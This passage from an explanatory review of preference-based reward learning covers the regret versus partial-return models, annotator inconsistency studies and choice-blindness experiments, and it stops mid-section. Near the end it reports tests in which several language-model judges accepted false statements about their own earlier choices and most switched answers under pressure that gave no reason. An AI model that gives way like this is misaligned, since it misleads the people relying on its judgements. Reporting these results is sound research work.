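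The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between weights, which Skalse and Abate object reveals little about decisions. For example, doubling every weight moves them a long way without changing what the agent should do. Two sets of tiny weights with opposite signs are close together, yet they reward opposite behavior. Hong and colleagues also assume a single best-fitting reward function, which excludes cases like the café.

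Skalse and Abate's guarantee, however, has to hold for every possible reward function, including one that takes away 94 points for driving to a café. They acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't among them. A designer choosing weights for three well-understood features can probably do this, but it is much harder with a neural network that can represent almost any reward function.

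### Modelling the mistakes

One response to a wrong error model is to build a better one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added false beliefs and inconsistency over time to the Boltzmann model. It represented the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and the $110, still a day away, feels like $55, so the person takes the $100.

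In one example, an imaginary person called Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. A program compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, and calculates how probable each is given the route taken. It can also find that Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

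In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes, temptation got the highest ratings. The ratings show that people find this explanation natural, but they can't show that it is correct, because Alice and Beth have no real preferences to check it against. The raters had also seen two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café.

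Chan and colleagues give an example of how a known bias can help with learning rewards. A rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, but an optimist takes a chance on the larger reward, which reveals which reward is larger.

### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system can't work out people's biases and preferences together just by watching them, however long it watches. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. The system sees only that behaviour, p(R).

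The basic proof is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour while ignoring the reward function. Suppose a commuter always takes the motorway. Perhaps the commuter likes the motorway and chooses well, or hates it and always picks the worst option, or has no preference and takes it automatically. All three explanations can predict every trip, so observing more trips can't show which is right.

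The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity if β can be negative, because changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves exp(β × r) unchanged. Researchers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A realistic account of human biases needs a long program, while "this person does whatever they do" needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the signs of a realistic planner and reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so the true account and its opposite are about equally simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the one-line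 proof, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one.

They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation can supply. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few of these as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks. When some reward functions were known, they trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning in those tasks, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in the others.

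With simulated people, learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit, even when it had known rewards to learn from. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists know about biases. Better networks might reduce these errors, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions.

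### People who are still learning

All the methods so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who improve while the system observes them, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The paper is purely theoretical, and its results depend on how the person learns.

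First they assumed only that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn the best action by predicting that the person's latest choice is best. But no method can guarantee learning how good the other actions are. If someone picks thrillers every time, they may dislike everything else or like all films equally. Both explanations fit the choices, so a system that has to guess can stay wrong by the same amount for ever.

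The result is better if the person makes Boltzmann errors and their estimate of each option's reward gradually becomes accurate. The system counts how often the person picks each option and uses the Boltzmann formula to convert these frequencies into rewards. Its average error shrinks towards zero if it knows β and the person tries every option. Early mistakes matter less as later choices accumulate.

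This extends the older results but doesn't replace them. It drops the assumption that people already know what they like, yet it still relies on the Boltzmann model, with its independent errors, to recover a full reward function. A person whose bad habits never fade, like some of the Overcooked players, doesn't meet the assumptions of either version. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also still applies, because assuming that people get better at pursuing their goals is a normative assumption.

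### An answer is behaviour too

The proof also applies to asking people directly. A commuter's statement "I prefer the motorway" is another piece of behaviour, and a suitable planner can make it fit any reward function. The same is true when the commuter sees that two answers conflict and changes one. To learn anything from the correction, the designer has to assume that an answer given after seeing the conflict is a better guide than the original.

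This assumes much less than a full model of human error does. The designer doesn't need a list of biases, a value of β or a discount factor, or to assume that mistakes are independent. The assumption is also easier to defend when the person answering is the designer, because a designer's considered answer partly decides what the system should aim at, while a commuter's answer is evidence about what the commuter wants.

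The assumption can still be false. A tired designer may change the correct answer, and the remaining answers will then be consistent with each other and with the wrong reward function.

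## The delivery-task studies: what people compare, and whether they can be taught to compare differently

The commuter compared complete trips, but many systems ask people to compare short segments, such as Christiano and colleagues' video clips, which usually end before the outcome is clear. The standard model assumes that people judge a segment only by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If so, a system that assumes partial return will treat some correct answers as errors.

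### Partial return and regret

Write R(σ) for the partial return of a segment σ. The standard model is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to partial returns, here with β = 1:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(R(σ₁) − R(σ₂))

The regret model also needs V(s), the highest return that anyone could still earn from position s. If every action has a predictable result, then

regret(σ) = V(start) − (R(σ) + V(end))

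V(start) is the best return available before the segment, and the part in brackets is the best total still possible after it. The difference is what the segment has thrown away, which is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. People tend to prefer the segment with less regret:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Suppose a delivery van is six squares from its destination. Each move costs $1, a coin is worth $1 and reaching the destination earns $50, so the best possible return from here is $44. A person compares two segments of three moves each.

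| Segment | Partial return | Best return still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the destination, onto a coin | −2 | 41 | 5 |
| Towards the destination, no coin | −3 | 47 | 0 |

Because of the coin, the partial-return model gives a 73% chance that the person prefers driving away from the destination, while the regret model gives a 99% chance that they prefer driving towards it.

The two models agree about complete trips from the same starting point, as long as actions have predictable results. No reward remains after a trip ends, and V(start) is the same for both trips, so it cancels. The commuter's choices between routes to work would therefore look the same under either model. The difference matters when a segment stops partway, as with the clips from Montezuma's Revenge.

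When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues define regret as a sum over the actions in the segment:

regret(σ) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it still incurs regret if the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

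### The human study

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a reward function and then asked for their preferences. The participants, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. An ordinary move cost $1 and a move onto brick cost $2. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the game. After practicing on several maps, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

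The researchers made bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to work out. This put the regret model at some disadvantage, because it assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour.

Of the 143 participants, 58 failed a test of whether they understood the game. Another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Knox and colleagues removed both groups, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The results therefore come from the most attentive third of participants and are weak evidence of what ordinary paid annotators would do.

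The researchers gave each model the true reward function, fitted its scale on part of the data and measured its loss on the rest. The last column below shows the loss as the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to people's actual answers.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Partial return, start and end, each with its own weight | 0.55 | 58% |

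Regret fits better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, and these may have been harder to predict than random pairs.

In the last row's model, with the weight on partial return set to 1, the best-fitting weights were 0.94 for the value of the end position and −0.53 for the value of the start. The regret model requires 1 and −1, and the partial-return model requires zero for both. So participants took almost full account of the value of the van's end position, but only about half account of the value of its starting position.

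Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They fitted this chance to the data instead of assuming 10%, but adding it improved none of the models.

### Better predictions and better driving

A model can fit people's answers better without producing a better agent, so Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the preferences and computed the best policy for each. They scored the policies on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1. With all 1,812 preferences, both models led to scores above 0.9. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached that level more often. But when the researchers tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps, they found no significant difference between the two models.

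These results overstate the partial-return model's performance, because the researchers collected some of the data specifically to help it. On the first batch of 1,437 preferences alone, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving.

The first batch compared only segments with the same number of moves. Adding $2 to the reward for every move raises both partial returns by the same amount, so it doesn't change any predicted preference. But a move that should cost $1 now earns $1, and the best policy is to drive around forever without delivering anything. A learner that assumes partial return therefore can't use these comparisons to distinguish the two reward functions. A learner that assumes regret can, because changing which actions are optimal also changes the regrets.

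The second batch included segments in which the van reached the destination or a sheep early, so the number of moves differed. When Knox and colleagues removed only the comparisons involving these segments, the partial-return model's score fell back to −12.7. Researchers often make every episode the same length to avoid this problem, but doing so can also affect which behaviour the learned reward function favours.

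### The identifiability theorem

Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the regret model always identifies the right behaviour. The theorem has these conditions:

- The learner sees every pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often.
- The person's answers follow the regret model. The segment with less regret wins more than half the time, and segments with equal regret win equally often.
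- The learner assumes the same model and picks the reward function and discount factor that fit best, out of all possible ones.

The learned reward function then has the same optimal policies as the true one, though the rewards it assigns may differ. The errors don't have to follow the Boltzmann distribution, and the theorem holds even if the person makes no errors.

In the proof, regret can't fall below zero, so the segments at the top of the person's ranking are those with zero regret, which contain only optimal actions. A reward function that reproduces the person's answers must put the same segments at the top, so it must make the same actions optimal.

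The partial-return model has no such guarantee. Besides the added constant, Knox and colleagues give two ways it can fail. One is the difficulty with gambles that Skalse and colleagues also found when people make no errors. The other arises when each segment is a single step, because the answers then contain no information about the discount factor. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for Boltzmann errors doesn't contradict this, because its assumptions, such as a known discount factor, rule out all three problems.

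The theorem is useful only to the extent that its second condition holds, and the fitted weights suggest that people follow the regret model only approximately. Such a mismatch may do more harm with the regret model than with partial return. In simulations where one model generated the answers and the learner assumed the other, the learner did worse when it wrongly assumed regret than when it wrongly assumed partial return.

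Regret also takes a lot of computation, because V depends on the reward function being learned. Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance and recorded how much of each reward feature each policy would collect from every square. The learner could then quickly calculate all 70 returns for any candidate reward function and use approximately the highest as its estimate of V. This worked for a game with six reward features, but choosing suitable policies would be harder in a complex task.

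### When a right answer looks like an error

The choice of model also affects which answers count as inconsistent. Suppose a participant prefers driving towards the destination over driving away from it onto a coin, as the regret model predicts. In another question, two equally short routes both take the van closer to the destination, and the participant prefers the one with a coin.

Under the partial-return model, these answers conflict. Both segments in the first question contain three moves and differ only in the coin, so the first answer means that a coin has negative value. The second answer means that it has positive value. No reward function for moves, coins and the destination can satisfy both answers, so the feasible region is empty. Under the regret model, both answers are correct and a coin is worth $1.

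If a system that asks people to revise conflicting answers assumed partial return, it would ask the participant to revise this pair. The participant might stand by both answers, and the designer might then look for a missing reward feature when none is missing. Or the participant might reverse the second answer to resolve the conflict, and the agent would learn to avoid coins. Fitting a Boltzmann model to the original answers doesn't avoid the problem. With one answer of each kind, a model that assumes partial return would estimate a coin's value as zero.

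Conversely, if a person compares only the rewards inside each segment, a detector based on the regret model will wrongly find conflicts in careful answers.

Cycles are safer evidence because both models give each segment a single number. A cycle is therefore a conflict under either model, and the test that multiplies the odds works under both. But conflicts that depend on reward features, like this one about the coin, are only as reliable as the detector's assumption about what people compare. A designer can reduce the risk of a wrong assumption by showing complete trajectories that start in the same place, or by telling people what to compare.

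### Teaching people the model

If people don't answer the way a learner assumes, researchers can change the learner or try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways to change how people answer, mostly with the delivery game. Each experiment compared a control group with two other groups, one steered towards partial return and the other towards regret.

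In the simplest experiment, people saw numbers for both segments on the screen while comparing them. One group saw each segment's partial return, labelled as its score. Another saw its regret, labelled as an opportunity cost, along with the two numbers used to calculate it. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use these numbers. The experiment tested whether people could be influenced, but a designer couldn't use this method in practice because calculating the numbers requires the true reward function.

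Another experiment trained people before they gave their preferences. One group learned to calculate the "score so far" (the partial return), and another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks segments with the same starting point in the same order as regret does. They practised on a dozen pairs with feedback and were also taught what not to do. The partial-return group, for example, was told to ignore whether the van might do better later. During the main task, the question named the quantity they had learned to calculate.

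The least intrusive experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?". The partial-return group was asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret group was asked which one "reflects better decision-making".

The researchers also repeated the training experiment, but after training on the van game, participants compared segments from a spaceship game with different rewards. This is closer to what a designer would need, because the designer could train people without knowing the reward function for the task they care about.

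The table gives the percentage of answers that matched an error-free version of each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Experiment | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
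| New question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

All the shifts towards partial return were statistically significant. The shifts towards regret were significant only when people saw the figures on screen or trained in the same game, partly because people already tended to judge by regret. In every experiment, the control group's answers matched regret better than partial return, which supports Knox and colleagues' original finding. People who trained for regret and then switched games also found it harder to concentrate than those who trained for partial return, and rated themselves worse at the calculation.

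The smaller experiments deserve some caution because the statistical tests treated every answer as a separate observation, although each person gave about 50. One participant who misunderstood the instructions or had an unusual habit could affect a tenth of a group's data.

A further experiment with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers compared regret with a model based on how much a segment improved the van's prospects, including through luck. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, and asking which path people would "prefer to start with" raised agreement with the other model from 67.8% to 69.4%. Neither change was significant. But by a different measure, the question about where to start unintentionally made the answers fit the regret model significantly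 better. Designers who reword a question therefore need to test the effect.

### Effects on the learned reward

Steering people towards a model usually helped a learner that assumed the same model. Reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often, both when people saw the figures and when they saw a new question in the original game. Training people in regret helped too, even in the spaceship game, where the training had not made their answers more consistent with regret. The researchers compared curves to judge these results and did not test them for statistical significance.

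Training people in partial return made their answers fit the model much better, but the learner did worse with these answers than with the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the added constant was the problem, because this experiment used mostly random segments and few that ended early. They added 50 artificial answers about segments that reached the destination early, and the results improved for all three groups. So people's answers can fit the assumed model closely and still lack information the learner needs.

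In the first version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) reported a less expected result. With larger training sets, a learner that assumed partial return did best with answers from the people who had trained in regret. They concluded that steering people towards regret seemed generally helpful in this task. In the revised version they offer a possible but untested explanation. A segment's regret is the sum of the losses from each action. A learner that assumes partial return may assign each action the negative of its loss as a "reward". An agent that maximises these values avoids every suboptimal action, so it behaves well even though the values are not the true rewards.

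This could help explain why the standard method often works despite its assumption. It would also make the learned numbers less useful elsewhere, because the loss from turning left depends on the destination, unlike the penalty for a move.

### Does this change what people want?

Training people to answer differently could change the preferences that the system is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person uses their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. For example, a participant who thinks a coin is worth $1 can say which segment has earned more so far, or which leaves the van in a better position, without changing how much they value a coin.

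The distinction is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. The researchers assigned the reward function, so participants had no wishes of their own about coins and sheep that the training could change. Someone who judges a chatbot or a care robot may not have a fixed reward function, and training could then influence what they value.

The researchers also asked the trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.3 for those trained in regret and 4.2 for those trained in partial return. People trained in partial return were often reporting a calculation rather than a preference. This may not be a problem if the learner treats the answers as calculations, but a designer shouldn't describe them as what people would choose.

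A related worry is that the training simply taught people the rewards more thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a group that understood the rewards better should fit both models better. Instead, each group fitted its own target model best in the main experiments. The researchers had also removed people who failed a test of the game.

Simply asking "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral either, because each person decides whether to judge the past or the future, and the learning algorithm is built on an assumption about which they chose. Telling people what to compare removes some of this ambiguity before they answer, whereas asking for a correction deals with it afterwards. Such instructions can't help someone who understands the question but misreads the map.

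### Regret in language-model training

The two models rarely differ for chatbots, because people usually compare complete answers to a single prompt, but they can differ when someone judges an unfinished piece of reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge such reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They cite psychological research on how people think about alternatives, and base their training method, RePO, on regret.

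Their definition differs from Knox and colleagues' in one respect. Knox and colleagues assume optimal behaviour after the segment ends. Kim and colleagues assume that the model that wrote the text continues in its own way, mistakes included. They show that the regret of a step can then be estimated from the probabilities that different models give to the text, without a separate reward model:

score = α × [log(π(step) / π₀(step)) + average of log(π(later step) / μ(later step))]

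Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before training, μ is the model that wrote the text, and α sets the scale. A higher score means less regret. The first term is the reward used in DPO. The second lowers the score if π would be unlikely to continue the text as μ did. RePO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, so it changes what people are assumed to compare but keeps the usual model of their errors.

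Kim and colleagues compared RePO with DPO and several other methods. The table shows results for three of these methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Arena-Hard measures how often a language model picks the trained model's answers over those of a reference model, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Method | Arena-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.5% | 56.7% |
| RePO | 60.1% | 65.5% |
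| Kahneman–Tversky optimisation | 63.9% | 67.4% |

RePO did much better than DPO, but Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which doesn't use regret, did better still. On Llama 3.1 8B, a simplified version of RePO that ignores which model wrote the text scored higher on MATH, 21.3% against 19.5%. RePO's gains over DPO therefore don't show that regret is the best explanation of preferences.

In another test, the researchers paired correct solutions with copies that had their endings cut off, and labelled the shortened copies as worse. With a smaller Qwen model, adding 30,000 of these pairs raised DPO's score on a set of school maths problems by about five points but barely changed RePO's. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that RePO already favours finished reasoning, as people do.

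None of this tests how people judge partial reasoning. The chat data were synthetic comparisons between answers from four language models, and the maths data paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The direct evidence that people compare regret still comes mainly from a few dozen people who judged three-move drives by a delivery van.

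## Repeated and swapped judgements in language-model feedback

In the delivery game, researchers could see which judgements were wrong because they had the true reward function, but nobody knows the true reward of a chatbot's answer. Researchers can still check whether people give the same judgement when asked the same question twice, and whether they notice when someone has changed their judgement. Two papers from 2026 use such checks to argue that much of the feedback used to train language models is less meaningful than the standard model assumes.

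### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two public datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice. Participants rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline because the researchers wanted to study disagreement instead of averaging it away.

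Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then paired similar prompts rated by the same person. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in the data.

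By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not caused by a few careless people.

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere in the paper, the same similarity threshold gives 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent, and the median of 56% seems to come from this larger set. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 comparisons between different chatbots' answers to the same opening prompt. If the larger set consists mainly of these, people are being counted as inconsistent for giving different scores to different answers, which is what they were asked to do.

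The PluriHarms figure is also too high. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected people to rate the two prompts differently in four of those pairs. In one of these four, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, someone rated the more harmful prompt higher, as expected.

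A stricter count in the same paper is more convincing. It finds 78 cases, or 12%, by including only gaps of more than 30 points between two versions of the same request and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between different requests. In one case, a person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

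Averaging would remove some of these errors. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores differed by one point because the differences went both ways. For the reactor request, 24% of annotators had gaps that large, and the averages differed by 15 points. Adding more annotators would measure that 15-point gap more precisely but not remove it. The gap may not be entirely a mistake, since one version mentions ignoring alarms and could reasonably sound more dangerous.

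### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow their explanation from research on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They had no real opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

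The paper divides annotators' answers into four categories:

| Category | Example from PRISM | Test | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Ask again later | Leave out or give less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | A neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in different words | Improve the question |
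| Artefact of measurement | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Change the order; look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Check that answers pass the other tests and predict real choices | Use for training |

The person in the last example probably has real views but hasn't settled them. All four examples come from 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 of these cases in the first category, 14 in the second, four in the third and one in the last.

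The researchers did this by judgement, without running the tests in the table. For instance, they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. They classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, but this largely follows from how they defined the category. They acknowledge that others might classify some cases differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the repeated ratings as coming from separate occasions, which is doubtful for some of them. After the opening prompt, PRISM participants rated two answers at a time from the same chatbot, and short replies such as "You're welcome!" can easily be identical. Several of the paper's nine examples come from the middle of a conversation, so the two answers were probably on screen together. Four of the nine include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the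 middle. These cases may therefore reflect how the slider works more than any change of opinion.

The 44 cases can't show how common such swings are, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. Kirk and colleagues made a fairer check by using every case in which one person rated identical answers to an opening prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people rated an identical answer, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points. Both samples were small, and most of the identical answers rated by one person were on screen together, but the results suggest that people disagree with each other far more than with themselves.

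### Why "helpful" passes every test

One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If someone asks a chatbot how to cope with losing a job, the first annotator always prefers the answer with more facts, and the second always prefers the kinder one. Each makes the same choice when the comparison is repeated a week later, with the answers swapped or the wording slightly changed, so both pass every consistency check even though they are judging by different criteria.

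Ghafouri and colleagues point out that what a designer should do depends on why people's answers differ. If two people want different things from a chatbot, it may make sense to train a personalised reward model for each. If they merely read the instructions differently, the designer should fix the instructions. To tell these cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the question, or using statistical tests to find questions that work differently in different groups. In their account, consistency is necessary for a valid answer but not sufficient.

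### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper claims that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by about 13 points out of 100, but the details in its appendix support smaller effects.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how widely the person's ratings vary. They then split the annotators at the median ratio.

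The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to come from adding the two. Because so many prompts were borderline, removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

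Less consistent annotators were more permissive, so their ratings didn't simply scatter around the same average as everyone else's. But this doesn't show that they were wrong. An annotator who scores every question about school records near 80 has a low ratio. Someone who gives 20 to a question about how schools store grades and 80 to a request for a child's personal details has a higher ratio and a lower average, but may have read the prompts more carefully.

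Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a designer couldn't screen out inconsistent people in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing them afterwards produces a better reward model.

### A weak preference or none

Unstable answers can still contain information. If someone picks A over B in 75% of situations, this can be read as a weak preference for A, which the Boltzmann model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right interpretation of a constructed preference, but they object that the same 75% could come from someone who always picks the answer on the left, if A was on the left three times out of four.

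A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supports the reply. Ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. As the Boltzmann model predicts, they were more consistent when their original preference was stronger, choosing the same answer 74% of the time if they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better".

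With only 75 comparisons, however, the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be luck. Some of the changed answers may also have been ties, since the scale included "about the same". The researchers kept only the "much better" answers for training and testing their reward model and discarded the weaker preferences.

People can be much more consistent when the task is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. However, judging how alike two answers are may be easier than deciding which is better.

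Rewording instructions doesn't always matter much either. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators rated examples under differently worded instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reactor example therefore shows a possible effect of wording, which may not be the usual one.

### Swapping people's choices

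Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On some trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Researchers have since found the same effect with consumer choices, moral judgements and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

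Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with chatbot answers. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had published for training chatbots. After some choices, they saw a new page with only one of the two answers, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and a request for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

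Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. Wu used language models to sort the explanations they gave:

| What the explanation described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21% |
| Neither, as in "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Participants made this kind of mistake in only about a fifth of the cases. In a third, they described their real choice, probably because they remembered it and hadn't read the page carefully. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, counting remarks in a questionnaire at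 the end.

The experiment tested whether people notice a false record of what they chose. Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, and ordinary annotation software would have recorded the original choices correctly, so the result doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. People may notice swaps more often when they care about the subject. Wu cites earlier work in which people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their stated moral and political views.

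### Language models as judges

Many developers now use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu gave fifteen models a similar test. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly congratulated it on having preferred the answer it had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

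This was an easier test than the human one, because the model's original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give a choice without reasons, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still rejected nearly all the false statements.

Most of the models switched answers when the message correctly stated which one they had preferred, instead of misstating it, then said that the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received the correct version of this test, the median rate of switching was 91%. Switching isn't always a mistake, but here the message gave no reason to switch. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

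These results suggest that a language model asked to correct its own conflicting judgements may simply follow any hint in the question about which answer is wrong.

### Training on swapped labels

In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset after swapping some labels at random. The average gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small network, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks as people did, fell much more slowly. The table shows the results for the small network.

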